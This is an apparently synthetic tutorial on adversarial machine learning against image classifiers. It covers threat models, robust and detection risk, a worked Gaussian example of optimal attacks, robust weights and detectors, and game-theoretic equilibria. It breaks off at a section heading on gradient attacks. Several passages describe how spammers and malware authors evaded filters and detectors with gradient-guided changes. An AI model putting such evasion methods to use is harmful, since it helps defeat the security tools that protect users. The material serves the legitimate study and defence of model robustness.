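# Attacking, defending and detecting: the three tasks of adversarial machine learning against a trained model

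## The setting: a trained model, an adversary and three tasks

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit how machine learning systems learn from data, and ways to withstand those attacks. Much of the field starts with a trained model that is in use, with fixed parameters, and an adversary who sends it inputs built to make it fail. This setting involves three tasks. The adversary searches for inputs that the model gets wrong, a designer tries to train a model that gets them right, and an operator tries to recognise such inputs as they arrive, in order to refuse or repair them. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, where researchers can state exactly what an adversary may change and can measure the result.

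### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a sequence of numbers, which for a picture are the brightness values of its pixels. Training sets the parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine which label the function returns for each input. The loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ is large when the model's output for $x$ is far from the correct label $y$. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over the training examples small, in the hope that the expected loss over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs will be small too. Once the model is in use, $\theta$ is fixed and the model computes $f_\theta(x)$ for each new input.

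The weak point is the word "expected". Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) observe in *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning, that accuracy on test data estimates an average, and that regions where ordinary inputs almost never fall barely affect this average. A model could score 100 percent and still be wrong throughout those regions. Ordinary use will rarely reveal the errors, but an adversary who picks the input can deliberately choose one from those regions.

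An adversarial example is an input that an adversary has altered or built so that the model gives a wrong label. Usually the adversary starts from an ordinary input $x$ and adds a change $\delta$ to get $x' = x + \delta$. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted attack as one that aims for any label other than the correct label $y$, so that $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label $y^*$, so that $f(x') = y^*$.

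*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its early contributors, describes an attack on the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot. A deep neural network turns each camera image into a set of features, and a simpler classifier uses them to tell apart 28 objects, including cups and detergents. Biggio and Roli adjusted the pixels of a photograph of laundry detergent so that the system labeled it a cup. To a person, the picture still showed detergent, and the alteration was barely visible even when it was larger than the minimum needed to cause the error. With a large enough change, however, the network's features for the altered detergent were indistinguishable from those for real cups.

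### Attacks on the finished model and attacks on its training

An adversary can also interfere earlier, while the model is still learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divide attacks by stage. Altering the inputs of a finished model to change its predictions is evasion. Tampering with the training data, the labels, the parameters or the training code is poisoning. A backdoor attack straddles the two: the adversary plants a pattern in some of the training examples and later adds the same pattern to an input, which the model then mislabels. It is the only attack in their taxonomy that needs control over both training and test data. (They also list privacy attacks, which extract information from a finished model without needing any wrong label.)

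The mathematics differs as well. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write poisoning as

$$\min_{\delta,\hat\theta}\ \|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| + \eta\,\|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = A(D + \delta),$$

where $D$ is the training set, $A$ the learning algorithm, $\theta^*$ the model the adversary would like the victim to end up with, and $\eta$ the weight the adversary puts on keeping the tampering small. Here $\delta$ changes the data and the parameters move in response, so the poisoner has to work out what a whole training run will do. In evasion $\delta$ changes a single input and $\theta$ is a constant. That makes evasion the cleaner problem, though the assumption of a fixed model has its limits. Some spam filters and intrusion detectors keep learning from the traffic they process, and against those, Papernot and colleagues note,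 an adversary can shift the model little by little with inputs sent while it is running.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli trace adversarial machine learning back to spam filtering and call it a misconception that the field began with image recognition in 2013 or 2014, where many accounts start. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, studied linear spam filters, which give each word a weight and add the weights up. A spammer who knows or can guess the weights starts with the most heavily weighted words, misspelling those that count as spam and adding those typical of honest mail. A few such changes got a message past the filter and left it readable.

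By 2010 the weakness of linear classifiers was common knowledge, and some researchers hoped that non-linear ones would do better. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it themselves. Their most aggressive attempt got 0.025 percent of the malicious files past a non-linear version, and they put this down to the non-linearity. The explanation did not last long. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper of 2013 that went onto an open archive four years later, pointed out that the gradient of a classifier's score shows which features to change and in which direction, whether or not the classifier is linear. Their adversary starts from a malicious file $x^0$ and solves

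$$\min_{x}\ \hat g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \leq d_{\max},$$

where $\hat g$ is the score for "malicious", or an estimate of it, and $d$ measures how much has changed. PDF files allow only additions, since removing content may break them. Even so, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), fewer than ten inserted keywords were enough to evade a linear detector, and the non-linear ones proved vulnerable too. The earlier test had mostly measured the weakness of the attack.

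Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar method in the same year while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the label a network gave it. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected visible differences in the background or in the shape of the object. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, and this surprise attracted most of the later research.

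Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change to an input that causes a given error, while Biggio and colleagues limit the size of the change and make the error as confident as they can. Biggio and Roli prefer the second approach for judging security, because a real attacker has no reason to stop just across the decision boundary, where a slight shift of the threshold would undo the attack.

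### How to write a threat model

A claim that a model is "robust" means little unless we know which adversary it is robust against. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence and ask that it specify the adversary's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an adversary with no limits could replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

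The adversary may want the model to give any wrong label or a specific one, and sometimes only one kind of error is useful. Malware writers, for example, want a scanner to label their programs harmless, but nobody gains much when it flags a harmless program.

Adversaries differ in how much they know about the model. With full, or white-box, access, the adversary has the architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. Anything less is partial access, called grey-box or black-box. The adversary may be able to send queries, perhaps a limited number, and read either the score for each class or only the winning label. Or the adversary may have the training data, or merely similar data, and use it to train a surrogate model to attack in place of the real one. Biggio and colleagues considered this case as early as 2013, with the adversary labelling the collected data by querying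 the target so that the surrogate imitates it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists a "no-box" adversary, who has no direct access. Even that adversary usually knows something about the model. As Biggio and Roli remark, anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

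Researchers usually assume that the adversary has full access to the model, although most real attackers do not. A model that withstands an adversary with full access will also withstand those with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true. Attackers can sometimes get full access, because companies ship models inside phones, where a patient person can extract and examine them.

Capability is the set of inputs the adversary may submit. For images the usual limit is a norm, a measure of the size of $\delta$, with a budget $\varepsilon$ that the size may not exceed. The two most common are

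$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each coordinate but lets the adversary alter all of them at once. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the adversary may spread across many coordinates or concentrate in one. The $\ell_0$ "norm" counts how many coordinates differ and suits inputs made of binary features. Using any of these budgets assumes that a small change does not alter the true label, so any change in the model's answer is an error. For malware, the constraint is instead that the altered program must still do its damage, however different its code looks.

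CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The test set contains 10,000 of them. A complete specification for CIFAR-10 might be as follows.

- Each input is a vector of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary receives a test image and has no say in which one.
- Any wrong label counts as a success for the adversary.
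- The adversary knows the architecture, the parameters, every preprocessing step and the full design of any defence. If the defence draws random numbers for each input, the adversary knows their distribution but not the draw.
- The altered image must satisfy $\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq 8/255$, and each of its coordinates must stay between 0 and 1.
- There is no limit on queries or computing time.
- The defender publishes the model first and does not change it afterwards.
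- The result is the share of test images that the model labels correctly under every allowed change.

Digital images store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so this adversary may change each value by up to eight steps, about 3 percent of the range. Changing all 3072 values by the full amount produces an image at a Euclidean distance of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$ from the original. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 would forbid that image but allow a change of 0.5 to a single value, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so a defence built for one budget is not guaranteed to work under the other. Carlini and colleagues conclude that an attack that exceeds the stated budget may be informative but does not refute the defence's claim.

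It is also impossible to check every case. If values can change only in whole steps, each value has up to 17 options, which makes about $10^{3780}$ allowed images around each photograph.

### Do real adversaries keep their changes small?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised the most thorough objection to this setting in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers on defences give the attacker a random input and allow only changes within a small norm. They looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to changes nobody can notice, and found none. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but does so by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and viewers put up with it. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close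 to. The literature's favourite example, a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, is the least convincing, since a vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag on it.

They sort attackers by what each attacker may submit. The strictest category allows only changes to a given input that no person could detect. The next three allow, in order, any change that preserves the content, as with the boxing match; any input that would not arouse suspicion; and any input that carries a certain payload, as with spam and malware. The loosest allows any input, which is the position of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone. A small limit on the $\ell_p$ norm of the change fits even the strictest category poorly, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but, for most pictures, is a large change in every $\ell_p$ norm.

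An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues supports the objection. They took the best defended model of the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The model had withstood every $\ell_\infty$ attack within a budget of 0.3, but its accuracy fell to zero when they altered background pixels without limiting the size of the changes, leaving the digit legible. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the model, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of how it worked.

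In reply, Carlini and colleagues concede that small-norm budgets are a poor match for real threats and that passing a small-norm test does not imply safety in a realistic setting. But they argue that failing it "almost certainly" implies failure in realistic settings too. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, and had already defended small-norm research as basic research in dissenting notes to the paper by Gilmer and colleagues. According to those notes, the small-norm problem began as a toy problem in which evaluation would be easy: if the change is small enough, the altered image's correct label is known without asking anyone.

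The "almost certainly" is a judgement from experience and cannot be a theorem. A pirate with a camera cannot set pixels to within eight steps, so the pirate cannot make every change the CIFAR-10 specification allows, and a model might in principle fail under that specification but withstand the pirate. The judgement is still reasonable, because if a model breaks under changes too slight to see, there is no reason to trust it under larger ones. It is fair to take a good score at 8/255 to mean that the model has met a measurable minimum requirement, but the MNIST result shows that the score may imply little more.

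Reporting accuracy at many budgets solves part of the problem with using a single one. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the permitted change, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still argues for such a curve as the main tool of evaluation, instead of one number at one $\varepsilon$. A curve can show that the more accurate of two classifiers degrades faster, but it doesn't solve the problem of cropped videos.

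### Three kinds of risk

With a threat model in place, one can define success exactly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives three definitions that cover the classifier alone, the classifier under attack, and the classifier with an option to refuse. The ordinary risk is the error rate on unaltered inputs:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\big].$$

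The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is just the share of inputs on which the model errs. One minus this risk is clean accuracy. The robust risk replaces each input by the worst one within distance $\varepsilon$:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\leq\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat x) \neq y\}\Big].$$

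An example counts as a failure if the model misclassifies any $\hat x$ in the permitted region. Since $\hat x = x$ is always permitted, robust risk is never lower than ordinary risk. Robust accuracy is one minus robust risk.

A detector, in Tramèr's sense, is a classifier with one extra output, $\bot$, which means that it rejects the input. For it he defines the robust risk with detection:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\leq\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x) \neq y \ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\Big].$$

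The first condition requires the detector to accept a clean input and label it correctly, so a rejection, $f(x) = \bot$, counts as an error. The second condition allows either the correct label or a rejection on an altered input. Without the first condition, a detector that rejected every input would have a risk of zero despite being useless; with it, that detector has a risk of 1.

Suppose a detector is given 1,000 clean images, rejects 50 and mislabels 40. Its ordinary risk is 0.09. Suppose also that for 210 of the remaining 910 images, there is an allowed change that the detector accepts and mislabels. Its robust risk with detection is then (50 + 40 + 210) / 1,000 = 0.30, and its robust accuracy with detection is 70 percent. Leaving the 50 rejections out of the errors would reduce the reported risk to 0.25. The definition counts rejecting an altered image as correct even if the alteration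 was harmless, so a detector with low robust risk may still reject slightly noisy photographs from honest users.

The maximum in these formulas makes the subject hard, because a worst case over $10^{3780}$ images can't be estimated from a sample as easily as an average can. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard in general. In practice, a researcher runs an attack and counts the failures it finds. The attack can miss adversarial examples, so the robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

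### The tasks side by side, and who moves last

| Task | Who chooses, and what | What stays fixed | What the chooser optimises | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The adversary chooses an altered input $x'$ for each $x$ | The model's parameters and any detector | The loss, or the confidence in a wrong label, within the budget | How far robust accuracy falls |
| Robust training | The designer chooses the parameters $\theta$ | The training data and the threat model | The expected loss under the worst allowed changes | Robust accuracy, alongside clean accuracy |
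| Detection and correction | The operator chooses a rule for accepting, rejecting or repairing inputs | Usually the classifier's parameters, and the threat model | Few errors on altered inputs at a low cost in clean ones | Robust accuracy with detection; for correction, robust accuracy after the repair |

The attack is one piece of the training problem. A designer who trains for robustness wants

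$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big],$$

and the inner maximum is exactly the adversary's task, with $\theta$ held still. But the adversary needs only one point in each region, while the designer needs every point in it to be safe. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason: to establish it, one has to show that no attack works.

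The order of play decides how difficult each side's task is. Let $a$ stand for a procedure that produces altered inputs and $R(f, a)$ for the error rate of model $f$ against it. Then it always holds that

$$\max_a \min_f R(f, a)\ \leq\ \min_f \max_a R(f, a).$$

On the left, the adversary commits to a procedure and the defender responds with a model suited to it. On the right, the defender commits first and the adversary responds. Each side does at least as well moving last as moving first, and the gap can be large. Gilmer and colleagues explain that a procedure that ignores the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train on them or learn to detect them. If the procedure depends on the defender's parameters, the distribution is no longer fixed. Several early detectors did well at detecting inputs from existing attacks, but Carlini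 and Wagner then designed attacks against those detectors and broke many of them. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this partly to the papers' failure to make clear which side was supposed to move last.

Computer security conventionally assumes that the adversary knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century cryptographic version of this assumption. A defender may still keep a secret, as cryptographers keep keys, provided it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input can qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because anyone who knows the original output can subtract it from the altered one to recover the vector.

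Real contests often go on for many rounds. When spammers began hiding their text inside images in 2005, filter makers responded within a couple of years with tools that extracted the text, and the spammers then added random noise patterns to the images. Biggio and Roli call this a reactive arms race and contrast it with proactive design, in which the defender simulates the next attack before releasing anything. An operator who can retrain every night may get by with defences that would fail against an adversary who moves last, if a day's damage is tolerable. The fixed model describes the time between two updates, when the adversary does move last.

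## A worked example: the best attack, the best robust model and the best detector

For a small enough problem, we can exactly compute the best attack, the best robust model and the best detector using little more than the normal distribution. The example in this section has two classes and 26 features, and each task calls for different weights on those features.

### The data and the standard classifier

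The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each feature is a class mean plus independent Gaussian noise:

$$x_i = \mu_i\, y + \sigma n_i, \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad \sigma = 0.6.$$

The first feature is strong, with $\mu_1 = 1$, and the other 25 are weak, with $\mu_i = 0.2$. The strong feature has the same sign as the label 95.2 percent of the time, while a single weak feature does so only 63 percent of the time. But the noise averages out when the 25 weak features are added, so their sum also has the right sign 95.2 percent of the time. The strong feature therefore carries half of the information, and the weak features together carry the other half. The adversary knows the model and may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 0.25$ (an $\ell_\infty$ budget).

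A linear classifier computes the score $w \cdot x$ and returns its sign. With equal noise in every feature, the log odds of the two classes are proportional to $\mu \cdot x$, so without an adversary the best classifier, linear or not, weights each feature by its mean, $w = \mu$. The margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the classifier is correct. For this standard classifier, the margin has mean $\mu\cdot\mu = 1 + 25 \times 0.04 = 2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\mu\|_2 = 0.6\sqrt{2} \approx 0.849$. The clean accuracy is $\Phi(2/0.849) = \Phi(2.36)$, or 99.1 percent, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

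### The best attack

Against a linear classifier the adversary has nothing to search for. Changing feature $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the margin by $y\,w_i\,\delta_i$, so the worst change moves every feature by the full budget in whichever direction hurts, $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Together these moves lower the margin by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The robust accuracy of any linear classifier on these data is therefore

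$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

For the standard classifier, $\|\mu\|_1 = 1 + 25 \times 0.2 = 6$, so the attack reduces the mean margin by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5. Accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.589)$, or 72.2 percent.

Most of this damage, 1.25 out of 1.5, comes from the weak features. A shift of 0.25 removes a quarter of the strong feature's mean, but it moves a weak feature's mean from 0.2 to $-0.05$. So after the attack, the weak features point on average to the wrong class, and the accuracy of a classifier that used only them would drop from 95.2 percent to 33.8 percent.

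### The best robust model

The designer chooses $w$ knowing that the adversary will respond with this shift, and so wants the fraction in the formula to be as large as possible. If the weights are not negative, the numerator is $\sum_i w_i(\mu_i - \varepsilon)$. A weak feature contributes $w_i \times (-0.05)$ to that sum, so any weight on it does harm. The best weights follow a simple rule: reduce each mean by $\varepsilon$ and stop at zero,

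$$w_i = \max(\mu_i - \varepsilon,\ 0).$$

The strong feature keeps a weight of 0.75 and the weak features have zero weight, so the model returns the sign of $x_1$. Its clean accuracy is $\Phi(1/0.6)$, or 95.2 percent, and its accuracy under attack is $\Phi(0.75/0.6)$, or 89.4 percent. The designer loses 3.9 points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains 17.2 points on attacked ones.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proved that a non-linear model cannot do better than the linear one when the two classes are equally likely Gaussians with the same covariance and opposite means. The linear model has at least 89.4 percent accuracy whatever the adversary does. The adversary can shift every input of a class by the same fixed amount, moving each feature's mean towards zero by $\min(\mu_i, \varepsilon)$. The two classes then have means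 of $\pm 0.75$ in the strong feature and zero in all the others, and even the best statistical test can tell them apart only 89.4 percent of the time. Because the two bounds are equal, neither the model nor the adversary can improve on this result.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) also derives the rule of shrinking the means, which statisticians call soft thresholding, for linear classifiers under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) extends the result that this rule is optimal among all classifiers to classes of unequal size. So even a deep network trained on unlimited data from this distribution would at best reproduce the sign of $x_1$.

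### The best detector

A detector may also refuse to answer. For a linear score, the natural choice is to reject inputs whose score is within $t$ of zero. A clean input must then have a margin above $t$, or the detector will reject or mislabel it. The adversary can lower the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ and succeeds only by pushing it below $-t$, so a safe input also needs a margin above $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - t$. Increasing $t$ raises the first threshold and lowers the second, so the best compromise is to make them equal, at $t = \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|w\|_1$.

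An input now passes both tests if its margin exceeds $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|w\|_1$, which is also the condition for an ordinary classifier to withstand an attack with half the budget. The best weights for the detector are therefore the means reduced by $\varepsilon/2 = 0.125$. The strong feature gets a weight of 0.875, and the weak features, which have zero weight in the robust model, get 0.075 each.

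With these weights $\|w\|_1 = 2.75$, so the detector rejects scores within 0.344 of zero. The clean margin has mean 1.25 and standard deviation 0.571. The share of inputs whose clean margin exceeds 0.344 is $\Phi(0.906/0.571) = \Phi(1.587)$, so the robust accuracy with detection is 94.4 percent. The detector rejects about 5.4 percent of clean inputs and mislabels about 0.25 percent.

This band comes from a general construction by Tramèr, which takes a classifier that is robust at half the budget and rejects any input within half the budget of a point the classifier labels differently. He also proves a converse, which implies that a detector scoring above 94.4 percent here would yield a classifier with more than 94.4 percent robust accuracy at 0.125. Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem rules out such a classifier, so no detector can score above 94.4 percent on this problem.

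The table compares the three sets of weights on all three measures. The first two allow no rejection, and the third uses the best band for each set of weights.

| Weight on the strong feature and on each weak one | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.2 (the means themselves) | **99.1%** | 72.2% | 93.0% |
| 0.875 and 0.075 (means reduced by 0.125) | 98.6% | 83.8% | **94.4%** |
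| 0.75 and 0 (means reduced by 0.25) | 95.2% | **89.4%** | 92.8% |

The last column is not the share of inputs labeled correctly. When the adversary shifts every feature by 0.25 against the label, the best detector labels 64.9 percent of inputs correctly, rejects 29.5 percent and mislabels 5.6 percent. Against the same adversary, the robust model labels 89.4 percent correctly and mislabels 10.6 percent. The detector makes about half as many errors, so it is the better choice if a person can review the inputs it rejects. If a rejection is as harmful as an error, the robust model is better.

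### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The robust model loses clean accuracy because it discards features that are informative but easy to overturn. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved a harsher version of this trade-off on similar data. Their strong feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise, and their many weak features have mean $\eta y$ and unit variance. If $\varepsilon \geq 2\eta$, then any classifier with a clean error rate of at most $\tau$ has

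$$\text{robust accuracy} \ \leq\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\tau.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier that is right on 99 percent of clean inputs can be right on at most 19 percent of attacked ones.

A budget of $2\eta$ lets the adversary move the mean of a weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which gives the weak features the same distribution as those of the other class. The strong feature is wrong 5 percent of the time, so a classifier with an error rate of 1 percent must usually follow the weak features when the two disagree. It will do the same when the adversary has reversed them. More training data cannot help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is a property of the distribution.

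In the example with 26 features, a full reversal would take a budget of 0.4. The standard classifier's accuracy would then fall to 31.9 percent, while the sign of $x_1$ would still be right 84.1 percent of the time. At a budget of 0.25, the theorem does not apply and the trade-off is milder.

The trade-off also depends on the norm that limits the adversary. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a mismatch between that norm and the shape of the noise. With an $\ell_2$ budget and noise that is equal in all directions, the best attack shrinks all the means in the same proportion. The relative weights then stay the same, so the standard classifier is also the most robust one. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, it would score 97.4 percent on these data, and no model could be more accurate with or without the attack.

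The same classifier is best for clean and attacked inputs only when the classes are equal in size. Dobriban and colleagues show that with unequal classes the trade-off returns even under an $\ell_2$ budget, because shrinking the means weakens the evidence in $x$ relative to the prior odds. In their example, the positive class makes up 20 percent of the data, the mean has length 1 and the budget is 0.5. The best threshold on the score $\mu\cdot x$ is 0.69 for clean inputs and 1.39 under attack, so no classifier minimises both risks.

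### Fitting a defence to one attack

Suppose a designer records the attack on the standard classifier and fits a new model to the altered inputs. In the recorded data the strong feature has mean 0.75 and each weak one has mean $-0.05$, so the new model uses these numbers as weights. It scores $\Phi(\sqrt{0.625}/0.6)$, or 90.6 percent, on the recorded attack, which is suspiciously higher than the best robust model's 89.4 percent. The attack pushed the weak features slightly past zero, and the new model uses that overshoot to predict the label.

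An adversary who sees the new model will lower the strong feature as before but now raise the weak ones, because their weights are negative. The new model's clean margin has a mean of 0.5, and the attack lowers it by $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, to zero. The accuracy is then exactly 50 percent.

Another round of fitting doesn't help. Under the second attack the means are 0.75 and 0.45, and a model fitted to them is over 99.99 percent accurate against it. The model's weights are all positive, so the adversary goes back to lowering every feature, and accuracy is again exactly 50 percent. This is the attack the designer started with, so fitting a model to it would start the cycle over.

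*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) describes situations like this with game theory. A best response is the most damaging attack on a given model, or the most accurate model against a given attack. An attack and a model that are best responses to each other form a pure Nash equilibrium. Lowering every feature by 0.25 is a best response to the standard model, but the two are not an equilibrium because another model is more accurate against that attack.

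The equilibrium attack is the one from the optimality proof. It lowers the strong feature by 0.25 and each weak feature by only 0.2, which brings the weak features' means to zero. A larger shift would push those means past zero, and a model could exploit that.

| Model | No attack | Every feature lowered by 0.25 | Strong feature lowered by 0.25, weak ones by 0.2 | Worst attack on this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
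| Standard | 99.1% | 72.2% | 81.2% | 72.2% |
| Fitted to the recorded attack | 85.4% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 50.0% |
| Robust | 95.2% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.4% |

"Lowered" means shifted against the label. The equilibrium attack does less harm to the standard model than the best response does, leaving it with 81.2 percent accuracy instead of 72.2. Its advantage is that the designer gains nothing by studying it, since no model of any kind scores above 89.4 percent against it. In this example, the error rate is 10.6 percent whether the attacker or the designer moves last, so moving last brings no advantage.

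A designer who fits a model to the equilibrium attack gets the right answer, but has to know that attack beforehand. Adversarial training therefore recomputes its attack as the model changes.

### When a designer should randomise

Pinot and colleagues regard this kind of equilibrium as trivial because it depends on an adversary willing to alter every input, including those already misclassified and those too far from the boundary to be worth attacking. They add a small penalty, either for the share of inputs altered or for the average size of the changes, and prove that no pure equilibrium then exists. With the penalty, the adversary alters only inputs that can be made to cross the boundary. This removes the correct class's inputs from a strip on one side of the boundary, so the designer's best response is to relabel the strip. The old attack is then no longer the best one.

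Their conclusion that no deterministic defence can be best against every attack applies to this penalised game. The usual threat model does not penalise changes within the budget. The Gaussian example shows that an equilibrium can exist under that threat model, but one need not exist in general. For example, an input might fool one model if the adversary moves it to the left and a second model if the adversary moves it to the right. Either model used alone fails every time. If the designer chooses between them by tossing a coin after the input arrives, any attack works only half the time, even though the adversary knows that the choice is random.

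Pinot and colleagues prove that, in the penalised game, some mixture of two models always does better than any given deterministic model in the worst case. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a mixture that gave 80 percent of the weight to an adversarially trained network and 20 percent to a second network trained on attacks against the first. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 that took both networks into account, the mixture scored 55 percent and the first network alone scored 42 percent. On clean images, the mixture scored 80 percent and the first network 83 percent. The theorem does not guarantee a robustness gain of that size. The 55 percent is also only an upper bound on the mixture's worst-case accuracy, and a change that works against both networks is harder to find than one that works against a single network.

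Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that one does, without restricting the adversary to a finite list of attacks, and gives algorithms that approximate the best finite mixture of classifiers. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) gives a narrower result, an equilibrium between an attack that steps along the classifier's gradient and a defence that adds random noise to the input. The noise has to suit the classifier, and the usual symmetric Gaussian noise is not optimal.

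Mixed equilibria also appear in experiments with image classifiers. In one game in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the defender deploys either a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses a surrogate of either kind. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the defender does best by using the undefended model 21.5 percent of the time, because neither model is better against both kinds of surrogate. Mixing helps the defender only if the attacker cannot see which model will answer.

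### What the example leaves out

The designer in the example knows the means exactly, but in practice a designer has to estimate them, and a feature whose true mean is just below the budget may appear to be just above it. The rule still seems to apply to real data. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found that the standard one gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of correlation. Discarding the weakly correlated pixels and training in the ordinary way also produced a robust classifier.

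With more than two classes, the solution can change abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues consider three Gaussian classes in a row, the middle one with 30 percent of the data and the outer ones with 35 percent each. For some budgets, the best robust classifier never predicts the middle class. If the middle region is narrower than twice the budget, an attacker can push any input in it across a boundary, so the designer does better to give the region to the neighbouring classes. Their solution for three classes has been proved optimal among all classifiers only in special cases, and in general its optimality is still a conjecture.

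Real images are not Gaussian, so the example does not show how large their unavoidable loss is. Bhagoji and colleagues estimated it directly for pairs of classes from three image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. If two images from different classes lie within twice the budget of each other, the adversary can turn both into the same picture, and every classifier must get one of the two wrong. Matching up as many such pairs as possible gives a minimum error rate. Adversarially trained networks did worse than this minimum under $\ell_2$ budgets, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the classes lay too far apart for the bound to be informative. Overlap between classes in these samples therefore does not explain most of the errors of current robust networks. However, the samples contain only 2,000 images per class, and a larger sample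 would contain closer pairs, which could raise the minimum.

The last simplification is that the model is linear. It applies the same weights to every input, so the best attack is one fixed shift per class, and a single formula gives the exact robust accuracy. In a deep network, the effect of a pixel depends on all the others, so the most harmful direction differs from image to image and changes as the image is altered. The adversary therefore has to search for it.

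## Attacking a fixed model with full or partial access

To attack a fixed model, the adversary leaves the parameters alone and searches over inputs. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the search as

$$\max_{x'}\ L\big(f(x'), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \leq \varepsilon,\quad x' \in [0,1]^d,$$

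where the last condition keeps $x'$ a valid image. What the adversary wants is a wrong label, but the label is constant on either side of the decision boundary and so gives no hint of which way to move. The loss $L$ stands in for it because it varies smoothly. With full access the adversary can compute the slope of the loss in every direction at once. With partial access there may be only the loss at chosen points, or only the label.

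### Following the gradient

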